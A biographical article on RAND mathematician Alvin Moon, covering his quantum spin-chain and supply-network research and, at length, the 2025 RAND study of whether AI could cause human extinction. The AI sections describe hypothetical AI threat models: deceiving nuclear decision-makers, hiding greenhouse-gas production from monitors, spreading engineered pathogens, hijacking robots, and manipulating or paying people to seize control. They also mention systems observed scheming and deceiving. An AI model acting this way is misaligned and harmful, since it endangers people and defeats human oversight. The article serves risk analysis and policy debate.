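# Alvin Moon, mathematician at RAND, and his work on AI risk

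## Training in mathematics and the move to RAND

Alvin Moon is a mathematician at RAND, a policy research institute in the United States. His doctorate and early papers are on the mathematics of quantum systems with very many interacting parts. At RAND, he and his colleagues have written about supply networks and the risks of artificial intelligence, including a 2025 report on whether AI could cause human extinction and a 2026 paper that uses risk indicators from ecology.

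RAND began in December 1945 as Project RAND, a military planning effort under contract to the Douglas Aircraft Company, and became an independent non-profit corporation in May 1948, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history by the operations research society INFORMS. It now has seven research divisions in the United States, covering subjects from the Army and the Air Force to health and education, and branches in Europe and Australia.

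### Degrees and posts

Moon earned a B.A. in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, and a Ph.D. in mathematics at the University of California, Davis. He finished the doctorate in June 2020 under Bruno Nachtergaele, with a dissertation titled *Stable Properties of Gapped Ground State Phases in Quantum Spin Chains*. The University of Copenhagen's notice of his hiring, *Alvin Moon, postdoc* (2020), gives these details. He started as a postdoc at the university's Centre for the Mathematics of Quantum Theory on 1 October 2020. He worked under Albert H. Werner on the classification of topological phases, and also hoped to study quantum information and quantum computing.

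Moon had moved to RAND by June 2023, probably no earlier than the autumn of 2022. RAND's staff page does not give the date he joined, so these dates are inferred from the addresses on his papers. *The double semion state in infinite volume* (Bols, Kjær and Moon, 2023) lists him at RAND in Santa Monica, California, in June 2023. *Stability of the Spectral Gap and Ground State Indistinguishability* (Lucia, Moon and Young, 2022) gives his address as Copenhagen. That paper first appeared online in September 2022, but the revised version with the Copenhagen address cites an article from March 2023, so either he was still there that spring or the address was out of date. The address is listed with a personal e-mail account, not a university one, which would fit someone who had already left.

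Moon is a mathematician at RAND. His staff page lists his current research as mathematical analysis applied to artificial intelligence and emerging technologies, cybersecurity, supply chains, and workforce development. He belongs to the International Association of Mathematical Physics and the American Mathematical Society.

### The spectral gap

Most of Moon's papers before RAND are about the spectral gap of quantum spin systems. A quantum spin is, roughly, a very small magnet, and a spin chain is a row of them. The chain's ground state is its state with the lowest possible energy, and the spectral gap is the difference between that energy and the next lowest. A system is "gapped" if this difference stays above a fixed positive value however large the system grows.

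The simplest example has spins that ignore one another. Put $N$ of them in a magnetic field of strength $h$, let each spin $s_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the energy be

$$E = -h\,(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N).$$

The energy is lowest, at $-hN$, when every spin is $+1$. The smallest possible increase comes from flipping one spin, which lowers the sum from $N$ to $N-2$ and raises the energy to $-hN + 2h$. The gap is therefore $2h$ however many spins there are, so the system is gapped. If the field weakened as the chain grew, say $h = 1/N$, the gap would be $2/N$, which shrinks towards zero, and the system would not be gapped.

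Physicists care whether a system has a gap because a gap constrains the system's other properties. Under fairly general conditions, for example, correlations in a gapped system decay exponentially with distance. Physicists also use the gap to classify systems. Two systems belong to the same gapped phase if one can change continuously into the other without the spectral gap closing. This classification is hard because, as Lucia and colleagues point out, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given one- or two-dimensional spin model has a gap, even within a restricted class of simple models. So mathematicians tend to start from a model already known to have a gap and study what happens when they disturb it.

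The difficulty is that a disturbance that is tiny at each site can be enormous in total. Suppose the field in the example is weakened by $\varepsilon = 0.001h$ at each of a million spins. The lowest energy moves by $1000h$, five hundred times the gap, while the gap itself only falls from $2h$ to $1.998h$. It is easy to see that the gap changes so little when the spins don't interact, but this needs a proof when they do, because simply comparing the total disturbance with the gap gives no guarantee for a long chain.

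Moon and Nachtergaele (2018), in *Stability of Gapped Ground State Phases of Spins and Fermions*, supplied such a proof for chains with two open ends, where earlier one-dimensional results covered chains closed into a ring. Write $\gamma_0$ for the original gap and $\varepsilon$ for the strength of the disturbance. Their theorem guarantees that the new gap is at least

$$\gamma_0 - (m + 2M_D)\,\varepsilon.$$

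Here $M_D$ measures the disturbance near the ends of the chain, and $m$ depends on the original interactions and on the disturbance in the interior. Importantly, neither grows with the length of the chain. As a made-up example, if $\gamma_0 = 1$ and $m + 2M_D = 50$, then a disturbance of strength 0.01 leaves a gap of at least 0.5, and a gap is no longer guaranteed once the strength reaches 0.02.

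The guarantee requires the original chain to be "frustration free", meaning that its ground state minimizes the energy of every interaction at once. The disturbance must also fall off quickly with distance, and the ground states must satisfy local topological quantum order, which roughly means that no measurement on a small region away from the ends can tell one ground state from another. Moon and Nachtergaele also extended the result to fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons. Their argument relies on a chain having only two ends, however long it is, and they note that higher dimensions need more careful analysis and more complicated assumptions.

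### What else survives a change

In *Automorphic Equivalence Preserves the Split Property*, Moon (2019) studied another property that one might hope to keep while changing a gapped system. When an infinite chain is cut at a point, its state has the split property if it is "quasi-equivalent" to some state of the left half combined independently with some state of the right half. For the states in his theorem, this means that for any tolerance, however small, there is a finite block of sites outside which no measurement distinguishes the original state from the independent pair by more than that tolerance (relative to the size of the quantity measured).

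The chain with every spin at $+1$ trivially has the split property, since its halves are uncorrelated. A chain with one entangled pair of spins across the cut also has it, because no entanglement between the halves remains once those two sites are left out. But the property fails if each site on the left forms a maximally entangled pair with its mirror image on the right, all the way out to infinity, because leaving out any finite block still leaves entangled pairs beyond it.

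Moon proved that the property survives if one deforms the state continuously using interactions that decay fast enough with distance. The strength of the interactions linking two sites a distance $r$ apart must fall at least as fast as $1/(1+r)^{\beta}$, for some $\beta$ greater than 3. This condition is less restrictive than those in earlier general results, which relied on interactions that stop at a fixed range or decay exponentially. The main tool is a Lieb-Robinson bound, which limits how fast a disturbance can travel through a spin system. The proof uses a version that does not depend on how many sites the measurement covers.

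He then applied this to the $\mathbb{Z}_2$-index, a label with two possible values that distinguishes certain phases protected by a symmetry. Under stronger assumptions, including decay faster than any power of the distance and a unique ground state, he showed that if one system in such a phase has a well-defined index, every system in the phase has the same well-defined index. The index could not be used to tell phases apart if it varied within a phase.

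A topological insulator has a gap in its interior but not at its edge, so a finite piece of it can look gapless. Earlier theorems that carry one ground state to another along a path of systems required a gap in every finite piece. Moon and Ogata (2019) dropped that requirement in *Automorphic equivalence within gapped phases in the bulk*. They assumed that the infinite system has a unique ground state with a gap, and that measured averages vary smoothly along the path. From this they obtained a continuous family of transformations that turn the first ground state into each of the later ones. The $\mathbb{Z}_2$-index therefore stays constant along such a path too.

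Moon's paper with Lucia and Young moved to two dimensions. It is about the AKLT model, named after Ian Affleck, Tom Kennedy, Elliott Lieb and Hal Tasaki. Spins sit on a lattice, and each neighbouring pair has higher energy the more the two spins combine to their largest possible total spin. In the decorated version, the lattice is a honeycomb with $d$ extra spins inserted along every edge. Lucia and Young, with Nachtergaele and two other mathematicians, had already proved a gap for $d \geq 3$. Moon, Lucia and Young proved that for $d \geq 5$ the gap is also stable, so small local disturbances do not destroy it. They believed this was the first rigorous proof of a stable gapped phase for a two-dimensional model whose interaction terms do not commute. Commuting terms are much easier to handle because they can be treated one at a time.

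The condition $d \geq 5$ comes from the proof method, not from any known change in the physics at $d = 5$. The proof needs the ground states of larger and larger pieces to converge exponentially fast to a single infinite state, and the paper gives a formula for the rate. The formula gives a rate of only about 0.003 at $d = 5$ and a negative rate at $d = 4$, where the bound no longer establishes convergence. Sharper counting might lower the threshold a little, but the three authors suspected that the undecorated honeycomb would need a different approach.

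Another quantum paper, *A Lieb-Robinson bound for quantum spin chains with strong on-site impurities* (2021), shows that sparse, strong impurities in a chain can reduce the size of a travelling disturbance, though the method does not show any effect on its speed limit. In the paper with the first RAND address, Moon, Bols and Kjær studied anyons, which are particle-like excitations of two-dimensional systems. For one model on an infinite plane, they worked out how these excitations combine and what happens when they move around each other.

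### Missing data in supply networks

Moon's first paper on economics is also about how much a result changes when the input is slightly wrong, but here the input is a table of purchases. In *Estimating systemic importance with missing data in input-output graphs* (2023), Geneson, Moon, Nicolas Robles, Aaron Strong and Jonathan Welburn wanted to know which firms matter most to an economy when some of the data on who supplies whom is missing. RAND's Homeland Security Research Division supported the paper, which extended earlier work for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

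An input-output graph is a network whose points are firms or industries and whose links show who supplies whom, and how much. No complete graph of the world's firms exists, because most countries do not require firms to disclose all their customers and suppliers. The US accounting rule that researchers have relied on covers only publicly traded companies and only links above a 10 percent threshold. Data on whole industries are better, but an industry total can hide the failure of one critical firm.

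The measure of importance is the influence vector, which gives each firm a share of a total of 1. Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of firm $i$'s purchased inputs that comes from firm $j$, let $W$ be the table of these shares, and let $\alpha$ be the share of labour in production, a number between 0 and 1. For $N$ firms the vector is

$$v = \frac{\alpha}{N}\,\bigl(I - (1-\alpha)W'\bigr)^{-1}\mathbf{1},$$

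where $W'$ is $W$ with rows and columns exchanged, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. There is a friendlier way to read it. Imagine a walker who stands at a firm. With probability $1-\alpha$ she moves to one of its suppliers, choosing each in proportion to how much the firm buys from it. With probability $\alpha$ she jumps to any firm at random. A firm's influence is the fraction of time she spends there in the long run. Replace firms with web pages and purchases with links, and this is PageRank, the measure behind Google's early search rankings.

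Three firms are enough to see how missing data does damage. (The numbers here are a small variation on a network in the paper.) Firm 1 buys all its inputs from firm 2, and firm 2 buys all of its inputs from firm 1. Firm 3 buys 80 percent from firm 1 and 20 percent from firm 2, and nobody buys from firm 3. Take $\alpha = 1/2$. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the three influences, the walk gives

$$x = \tfrac12(y + 0.8z) + \tfrac16, \qquad y = \tfrac12(x + 0.2z) + \tfrac16, \qquad z = \tfrac16.$$

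The first row of the table gives the solution. The other rows show what an analyst would compute if one of firm 3's purchases were missing and the rest were rescaled to 100 percent.

| What the analyst sees | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All purchases | 0.433 | 0.400 | 0.167 |
| Firm 3's 20% purchase from firm 2 missing | 0.444 | 0.389 | 0.167 |
| Firm 3's 80% purchase from firm 1 missing | 0.389 | 0.444 | 0.167 |

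Losing the small purchase shifts the numbers by about 0.01 and leaves the ranking alone. Losing the large one puts the wrong firm first.

The paper's main theorem covers the case where at most a share $\delta$ of each firm's purchases is missing. The proof has two steps. Removing up to a share $\delta$ of a firm's purchases and rescaling the rest changes that firm's row of the table by at most $\delta + \delta/(1-\delta)$ in total. A known result about PageRank, from Ilse Ipsen and Rebecca Wills, then says that the influence vector moves by at most $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the largest change in any row. Put together, the total error is at most

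$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\delta(2-\delta)}{1-\delta}.$$

For the missing 20 percent purchase, the bound is 0.45 and the true total error is 0.022, so the bound can be very loose in a particular case. But no general bound can shrink faster than in proportion to the missing share $\delta$, because Geneson and colleagues built networks in which the error is proportional to $\delta$. The best constant factor is still unknown.

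The errors are worse when a share of the firms have missing data than when each firm is missing a share of its purchases. In the paper's examples, nearly every firm in a large network depends on firm 1, but the records of firm 1's sales to most of the others have been deleted. Only one firm has missing data, a vanishing fraction of the network, yet firm 1's computed influence falls to almost nothing and firm 2 takes its place, with an influence of about one third if $\alpha = 1/2$. So an analyst who knows that 99 percent of firms have complete records knows very little about how good the ranking is.

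Gaps that fall at random do much less harm. Suppose there are 100 firms, every pair trades at least \$100,000, and each dollar of trade has an independent even chance of going unrecorded. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the paper's formula gives a probability above 99 percent that the total error is below about 0.06, even though half the data is missing. Real gaps probably do more harm, because a reporting threshold removes whole links rather than scattered dollars.

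The paper also examines whether one can judge a firm from its neighbourhood alone. This is possible in a chain-like network with weak links between successive groups of firms, where the error from ignoring everything more than $k$ groups away shrinks exponentially with $k$. It is not possible in every network, and the paper gives an example where complete data close to a firm still leaves a large error.

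All of this depends on the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard model of production in which each firm spends a fixed fraction of its sales on each input, whatever shocks occur. In reality, a firm that loses a supplier may switch to another, and the paper lists a more flexible model as future work.

### Randomized zero forcing

*Randomized Zero Forcing* (Geneson, Hicks and colleagues, 2026), a second network paper, appeared in February 2026. It gives no affiliations, but the Alvin Moon it lists is almost certainly the same person. Geneson and Robles are co-authors again, and the paper cites the 2023 one. The entry *Alvin Moon* in a database of computer science authors puts both papers under a single ORCID, an identifier that distinguishes researchers with similar names. The entry *Alvin Moon* in the MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists the 2023 paper alongside the quantum ones.

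The paper models how failure spreads from supplier to customer. In each round, a healthy firm fails with a probability equal to the share of its inputs that comes from failed firms. Geneson and colleagues studied how many rounds it takes, on average, for everything to fail, and tried the model on 2024 data for 15 sectors of the US economy. A failure that starts in government takes about 385 rounds to reach every sector, one that starts in utilities about 934, and one that starts in construction about 16,650. The figures are so large because many sectors buy mostly from themselves. A round has no fixed length in days, so the figures are useful only for comparing sectors. The researchers did not intend the example as an economic analysis. They used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to develop proofs and to help write the paper.

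## The 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. They wanted to know whether an AI that tried to kill every human could succeed. They considered nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and powerful greenhouse gases, and concluded that causing extinction by these means would require overcoming major obstacles, but they could not rule it out.

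In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), an essay for Scientific American, Vermeer writes that he proposed the project even though pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more tangible concerns than "AI doom". He describes the team as a scientist (himself), an engineer and a mathematician. Moon is presumably the mathematician, since that is his job title, which would make Lathrop the engineer. Vermeer does not explain why Moon joined or who wrote which parts.

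Vermeer is a senior physical scientist at RAND who works on science and technology policy for homeland security, criminal justice, the intelligence agencies and the armed forces. He has a Ph.D. in chemistry and is an expert on the threat quantum computers pose to cybersecurity, according to Lawfare's profile *Michael Vermeer*. Lathrop's publications, listed on RAND's page *Emily Lathrop*, are mainly about robotics, military uses of AI, and AI in biology. She is probably the Emily Lathrop who wrote a profile of herself, *Emily Lathrop*, for a science outreach website. At the time, she was a doctoral student in robotics at the University of California, San Diego, and had an undergraduate degree in computer science and electrical engineering.

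### The hypothesis and the method

The team hypothesized that no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, reasoning that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis.

In this study, an extinction threat is something that could kill every human being. Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If 5,000 would be enough, an attack on a population of 8 billion would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of it. Other writers use looser definitions. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) included events that kill "almost all" humans. A disaster that killed 99 percent of people might well meet their definition, but it would not meet RAND's because 80 million people would survive.

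In the report, Vermeer and his co-authors are less confident about survivors' prospects than he is in his essay. They warn that even a viable population might face a high risk of extinction after a collapse, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. So some disasters that do not meet the strict test at first might still end in extinction later.

The hypothesis is also much easier to refute than to confirm. One convincing scenario would refute it, but failing to find one among three candidates would not show that none exists. A merely plausible scenario would not refute it, because the hypothesis contains the word "conclusively".

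Vermeer and his colleagues used scenario-based analysis, working out step by step what would have to happen for AI to cause human extinction, without assigning it a probability. Vermeer notes that forecasters often put the chance of this happening by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, but he and his colleagues doubted that such numbers help anyone make policy or reduce risk. They have a point, since a chain of steps shows where someone could intervene, which a figure like 5 percent doesn't. But without probabilities, it is hard to decide how much money or effort the risk deserves compared with others.

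The researchers also left motive aside and asked only whether an AI could succeed if it tried. In *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the news site The Sociable called the scenarios war games and simulations. That is misleading, because Vermeer describes a team reasoning through scenarios, not playing them out.

### Nuclear weapons

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon considered three ways AI might cause nuclear war, as quoted in The Sociable. A government might deliberately bring AI into its nuclear decision-making. AI might deceive the people who can order a launch, either with disinformation about an adversary or with manipulated technical data. Or AI might take control of the weapons without authorization, most likely through computer networks, at a future time when safeguards are weak.

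None of this settles whether everybody would die. In his essay, Vermeer therefore supposes that an AI can launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the nine nuclear powers. He gives three reasons why people would probably survive:

- The explosions could not reach everyone. Spread evenly over the Earth's land, 12,000 warheads come to one for every 12,500 square kilometres, an area larger than Jamaica, while the blast of a typical warhead destroys buildings for only a few kilometres around.
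- Fallout could not cover all the usable farmland, because there are too few warheads.
- Soot from burning cities would darken the sky and cool the planet, a "nuclear winter". But even if the AI aimed at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The meteor comparison is the weakest of these, since producing less ash than that impact doesn't by itself show how many people would have enough to eat. Vermeer says only that a nuclear war would "most likely" fall short of extinction. The report is firmer about the scenario, finding "no plausible way" for AI to overcome the existing constraints.

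This conclusion depends little on how capable the AI is, because Vermeer already assumes it controls every warhead in the world. It depends much more on how many warheads there are. The world had roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and a return to such numbers would be a reason to redo the analysis.

### Powerful greenhouse gases

Vermeer doesn't think ordinary climate change would cause human extinction either, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them would leave no habitable place on Earth. The AI would have to organize their manufacture and hide this from international monitors. It might stockpile the gases and then release them together.

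A few hundred megatons is less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, as Vermeer points out, but making that much of a potent greenhouse gas would be harder than the comparison suggests. Sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas used in electrical equipment, warms the planet roughly 24,000 times as much over a century as the same mass of carbon dioxide. The world emits about 9,000 tonnes of it a year, so 300 megatons would equal more than 30,000 years of emissions, and an industry large enough to make that much would be difficult to hide.

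It is also possible to estimate roughly how much warming this would cause. Mixed through the atmosphere, 300 megatons of sulphur hexafluoride comes to about 11.5 parts per billion, and each part per billion traps about 0.57 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and warms the Earth by about 3 °C. So the warming is approximately

$$\frac{11.5 \times 0.57}{3.9} \times 3\,^\circ\mathrm{C} \approx 5\,^\circ\mathrm{C}.$$

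That would be a catastrophe, but it probably wouldn't make the poles uninhabitable. At 900 megatons, the same calculation gives about 15 °C. Vermeer does not name the gases, and a mixture of gases, or a climate that grows more sensitive as it warms, could change the answer. Still, the claim seems to hold only at the upper end of "a few hundred" megatons or with strong extra warming.

Moon and his co-authors took the greenhouse gas scenario more seriously than the nuclear one. They called it a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". To refute the hypothesis, a scenario needs a mechanism that can kill everyone and a reason to think that AI could set it in motion. The nuclear scenario lacks such a mechanism. They accepted that greenhouse gases could kill everyone, but considered the falsification only potential because they could not say what AI would contribute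 that a determined group of humans could not.

On pathogens, they could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

Moon and his coauthors also recognized that a capable attacker might combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a pandemic. This makes the separate findings on each method less reassuring, though how much less depends on whether the attacks miss the same people. Suppose, for illustration, that one attack spares one person in 100 and another spares one in 1,000. If the two are independent, about 80,000 people out of 8 billion survive both. But if everyone who escapes the deadlier attack also escapes the other, perhaps because they live somewhere very remote, 8 million survive.

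### What an AI would need

From the three scenarios, the authors drew up a list of four capabilities that an AI would need in order to create a true extinction threat:

- **An objective.** The AI would have to aim at human extinction. In the scenarios they studied, the authors did not think extinction was plausible unless someone intended it.
- **Access to physical systems.** It would have to work through machines that act on the world, such as weapons or chemical plants.
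- **Survival without people.** It would have to keep running after the humans who maintain its power supply and computers were gone.
- **Persuasion and deception.** It would have to get people to help it, and avoid detection for long enough to succeed.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. He adds that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, since developers are already building more autonomous systems and have observed some that can scheme and deceive.

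The third capability doesn't fit the greenhouse gas scenario very well. After a pandemic, the AI would have to outlast its maintainers to find and kill isolated communities, but gases that persist for centuries would go on heating the planet even if the AI stopped running. The Sociable's account of the report doesn't include survival among the three minimum capabilities for this scenario, which are organizing chemical production on a large scale, hiding the plan and its effects, and having the objective. An AI might still need to survive without its maintainers if society began to collapse before the work was finished, but that is a weaker requirement than the one in the general list.

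The list can also serve as a source of risk indicators, which are observable signs or computed quantities that show whether a danger is growing. Two possible indicators, which are not RAND's, are how far machines can run power stations and data centres without people and how many chemical plants accept instructions from AI systems. If all four capabilities are necessary, the one that is furthest away gives the best indication of how much time is left. The ability to survive without people seems a good candidate. But if extinction could happen in even one scenario without that ability, tracking it would make the danger seem further away than it is.

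Whether an AI would need the objective of causing extinction is also open to question. Many people who worry about AI imagine a system that destroys humanity as a side effect of pursuing another goal, much as people destroy habitats when they build roads. The study's claim about intention is reasonable for the scenarios it covers, because producing hundreds of megatons of a rare gas would have to be deliberate, but it applies only to those scenarios and doesn't show that every route to extinction requires intention.

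Vermeer and Lathrop returned to physical access a few months later, without Moon, in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025). The paper examined what could happen if robots became common and someone connected them to artificial general intelligence (AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can). They worry that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of a hostile person or AI. In one example, hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where about a million people live or work, while others block the roads against emergency services. This is nowhere near extinction, but it suggests how an AI could gain physical access without building anything, by taking over machines that people had bought for other purposes.

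Vermeer and colleagues suggest precautions such as keeping general-purpose AI out of robot controllers, allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorized station, and giving each robot only the abilities its job requires. They admit there are few ways to restrict dangerous combinations of abilities without economic cost. They want governments to start now, because designs and standards will be harder to change once the robots are in use.

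### Vermeer's advice

Based on these scenarios, Vermeer ends his essay by recommending fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, and better surveillance for pandemics. All of these would reduce the danger from both AI and human attackers. He also supports research on AI safety, and thinks even people who don't believe in the extinction risk should support it, because the same precautions would prevent smaller, more certain harms.

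He opposes shutting down AI development. He thinks a shutdown makes sense only if people care little about the benefits of AI, and that they care a great deal. He writes "we", but the essay appeared under his name alone, so it is not good evidence of what Moon or Lathrop thinks about a shutdown.

The argument has a gap because someone can value the benefits of AI highly and still prefer to wait for them if waiting makes a disaster less likely. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how likely the disaster is and how much a delay would help. Vermeer calls the catastrophe "highly uncertain", but his team had declined to estimate its probability. Without at least a rough estimate, it is hard to weigh the benefits against the risk. Two readers could accept every scenario in the report and still reach opposite conclusions about a shutdown if one thinks the chance of extinction is one in ten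 and the other thinks it is one in a million.

### The loss-of-control objection

A month after the report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025), a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take over. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million. An AI might also take over without much force, by manipulating what people believe or by paying them with stolen money. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

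The disputed premise is that humanity would still be free to resist. In the greenhouse gas scenario, the AI has to hide the factories because governments would otherwise close them. An AI that already ruled could run them openly. It could also order people to maintain its computers until it had replacements, and it could spend centuries looking for remote communities. So the obstacles that the RAND authors found mostly apply to an attack on people who are still free to resist.

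The Observatory cross-posted its reply to the forum LessWrong, where a commenter defended the report. The commenter argued that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrower question and that bringing in loss of control "moves the goalpost". The commenter also denied that control would make it any easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The Observatory's side replied that whoever controls a population can, by definition, do what they want with it, including ordering some people to kill the rest.

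The commenter is right about the nuclear scenario alone, since blast and fallout work the same way whoever is in charge. But the point does not apply to greenhouse gases, where secrecy is one of the main difficulties. The report's question was also narrow, but Vermeer told a general audience that it would be "very hard" for AI to kill everyone. Readers would naturally take that to include an AI that had seized power first.

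The Observatory's argument has a weak point too. If control means the power to do anything, extinction is easy after a takeover, but all the difficulty then lies in the takeover itself. Rotterdam is a poor guide to that difficulty, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country. Germany also needed soldiers and officials to hold the country afterwards, and the occupation still lasted only five years. An AI would need an equivalent means of enforcing its orders worldwide for as long as its plan took. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon did not test whether that is possible. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

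The Observatory also objected that nobody can predict the methods of something much more intelligent than themselves, so there was no reason to stop at three scenarios. The commenter answered that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of one that RAND had missed. The Observatory's logic is sound, because three scenarios cannot establish a claim about all scenarios. But the commenter's request is also fair, because if any unspecified method counts, no study could ever provide evidence that the risk is low.

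The Observatory did praise the full report as more nuanced than Vermeer's essay, and it approved of the focus on what AI can do instead of what it wants. It also noted that Moon and his coauthors treated two of the nuclear routes, deception and unauthorized control, as serious risks even though they did not expect extinction to follow.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose references include the RAND study, concluded that current systems do not seem able to take control of humanity, according to Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios reported in September 2026 that AI would first have to become much better at carrying out long plans by itself, hiding its actions from its supervisors, reaching systems in the outside world and preventing people from switching it off. Access and concealment are also among the four capabilities that Vermeer and his co-authors set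 out in the RAND study. But loss of control may require less than those four, because an AI could disregard human instructions without aiming to cause extinction, and it could seize power while people still maintained its computers. Axios also cited recent cases in which AI agents had acted maliciously and on their own, much like the rogue systems that some people fear.

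## Biological risk in the work of Moon and his co-authors

Moon's only known work on biological risk is the pathogen scenario in the 2025 extinction report, which he wrote with Vermeer and Lathrop. Other RAND researchers have written a good deal about AI and biological weapons. Lathrop co-wrote one of their papers, but Moon is not known to have co-written any.

### The pathogen scenario

Writing in Scientific American, Vermeer considers a hypothetical pathogen that is 99.99 percent lethal. If it infected all 8 billion people, one in 10,000 would live:

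$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times (1 - 0.9999) = 800{,}000.$$

Those 800,000 survivors are more than a hundred times the few thousand people he thinks could eventually revive the species. That comparison is a little too comforting, though, because the survivors would be scattered. If the deaths fell evenly, a city of 10 million would have 1,000 survivors and a town of 10,000 would have one. A few thousand may also be too few. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, offers a guess that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, since such small groups might fail to grow enough food or to survive a natural shock. Even so, 800,000 is ten times the top of that range.

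Vermeer and his co-authors still called pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because they did not think 99.99 percent was the limit. They judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality close to 100 percent, and that AI could spread it quickly around the world. The survivors would then be mainly people who never caught the disease. Vermeer expects some communities to isolate themselves as soon as they understand the danger. He calls this the key limitation, since the AI would have to infect them despite their isolation or kill them by other means.

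A little more arithmetic shows how much isolation matters. Let $\ell$ be the share of infected people who die and $u$ the share of people who never become infected. The number of survivors is

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \bigl[\,u + (1-u)(1-\ell)\,\bigr].$$

| Never infected | Lethality | Survivors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 1 person in 1,000 | 99.99% | 8.8 million |
| 1 person in 1,000 | 100% | 8 million |
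| 1 person in 1,000,000 | 100% | 8,000 |

If one person in a thousand escapes infection, it makes little difference whether the disease kills everyone it infects. These survivors would also be better off than people spared at random, because whole communities would survive with their farms, tools and doctors. New Zealand, which has about 5 million people, kept Covid-19 almost entirely out for much of 2020 and 2021. But it continued to import fuel and medicine, which it could not do if the rest of the world had died. It also had some warning, and a faster pandemic would give less.

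To reach isolated communities, the AI would also have to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. The RAND authors, quoted in The Sociable, expect that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

The authors thought the pathogen might not have to stay more than 99 percent lethal if nuclear strikes on the survivors followed. But 99 percent lethality would leave about 6,700 people for each of the world's nuclear warheads, and a disease that spares people at random would leave few population centres to target. The combination looks more dangerous if most survivors are in a few isolated places.

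This helps explain why the authors could neither call extinction likely in this scenario nor rule it out. "Plausible" in Vermeer's essay does not mean "probable". The claim of plausibility depends heavily on the judgement that near-total lethality is achievable, and the essay gives no evidence for that judgement.

### Robots and human helpers

The AI in this scenario would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that such robots may not be far off, and that an AI could hire people or talk them into helping. It also quoted the view of Moon and his co-authors that various human actors might one day be able to carry out an attack with a novel pathogen.

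The LessWrong commenter who defended the report on other points agreed with the Observatory here and thought existing machines were probably good enough to spread a disease. The Observatory's reply to the commenter was about loss of control and did not discuss robots.

The objection is stronger for the start of a pandemic than for the end of one. An AI can pay people while money is worth something and while they don't know what they are helping with. Neither condition would hold after a collapse, when the task would be to reach the last isolated communities. Robots would not need wages, but they would need electricity and spare parts in remote places after most industry had stopped. So the authors' point about capable robots holds up fairly well for hunting down survivors, unless the AI already ruled the world and had plenty of time to prepare.

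### Who worked on what

The 2025 authors did not say who wrote the pathogen chapter. Moon and Lathrop, but not Vermeer, had also co-written an earlier RAND report with Willis, Narayanan and others, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers six dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Congress required the assessment in a 2022 law, and the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked RAND for it.

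The report includes a chapter on pandemics, but it lists Daniel Gerstein and Bianca Espinosa, not Moon, as the team for that subject. Moon worked on nuclear war with Edward Geist, and Lathrop worked on AI with Nidhi Kalra.

According to the 2024 report's table of contents, the nuclear chapter includes a section headed "Nuclear War Is Unlikely to Pose a Risk of Human Extinction". Moon, Vermeer and Lathrop reached a similar conclusion a year later about a nuclear war started by AI. According to the 2024 report's summary, however, severe ecological damage after a nuclear war could result in extinction. Moon may have handled the nuclear scenario again in 2025, and Lathrop, who went on to write about biosecurity, may have handled the pathogens. This is a guess based on their other work and on RAND's staff page for Moon, which does not list biology among his research areas.

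The chapter on AI, Kalra and Lathrop's subject, also covers pandemics. According to the chapter, AI could make a deliberate pandemic more likely because it gives many more people access to knowledge that used to stay within supervised research institutions. But an attacker would also need physical tools and would have to make something that works, and the path from knowledge to practice is "long and difficult". Willis and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that AI's effect on existing dangers would lead to a global catastrophe in the period they studied. They also found little evidence for judging the risk from engineered pathogens, which is a reason for caution about the claim of near-total lethality.

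### Do language models help an attacker?

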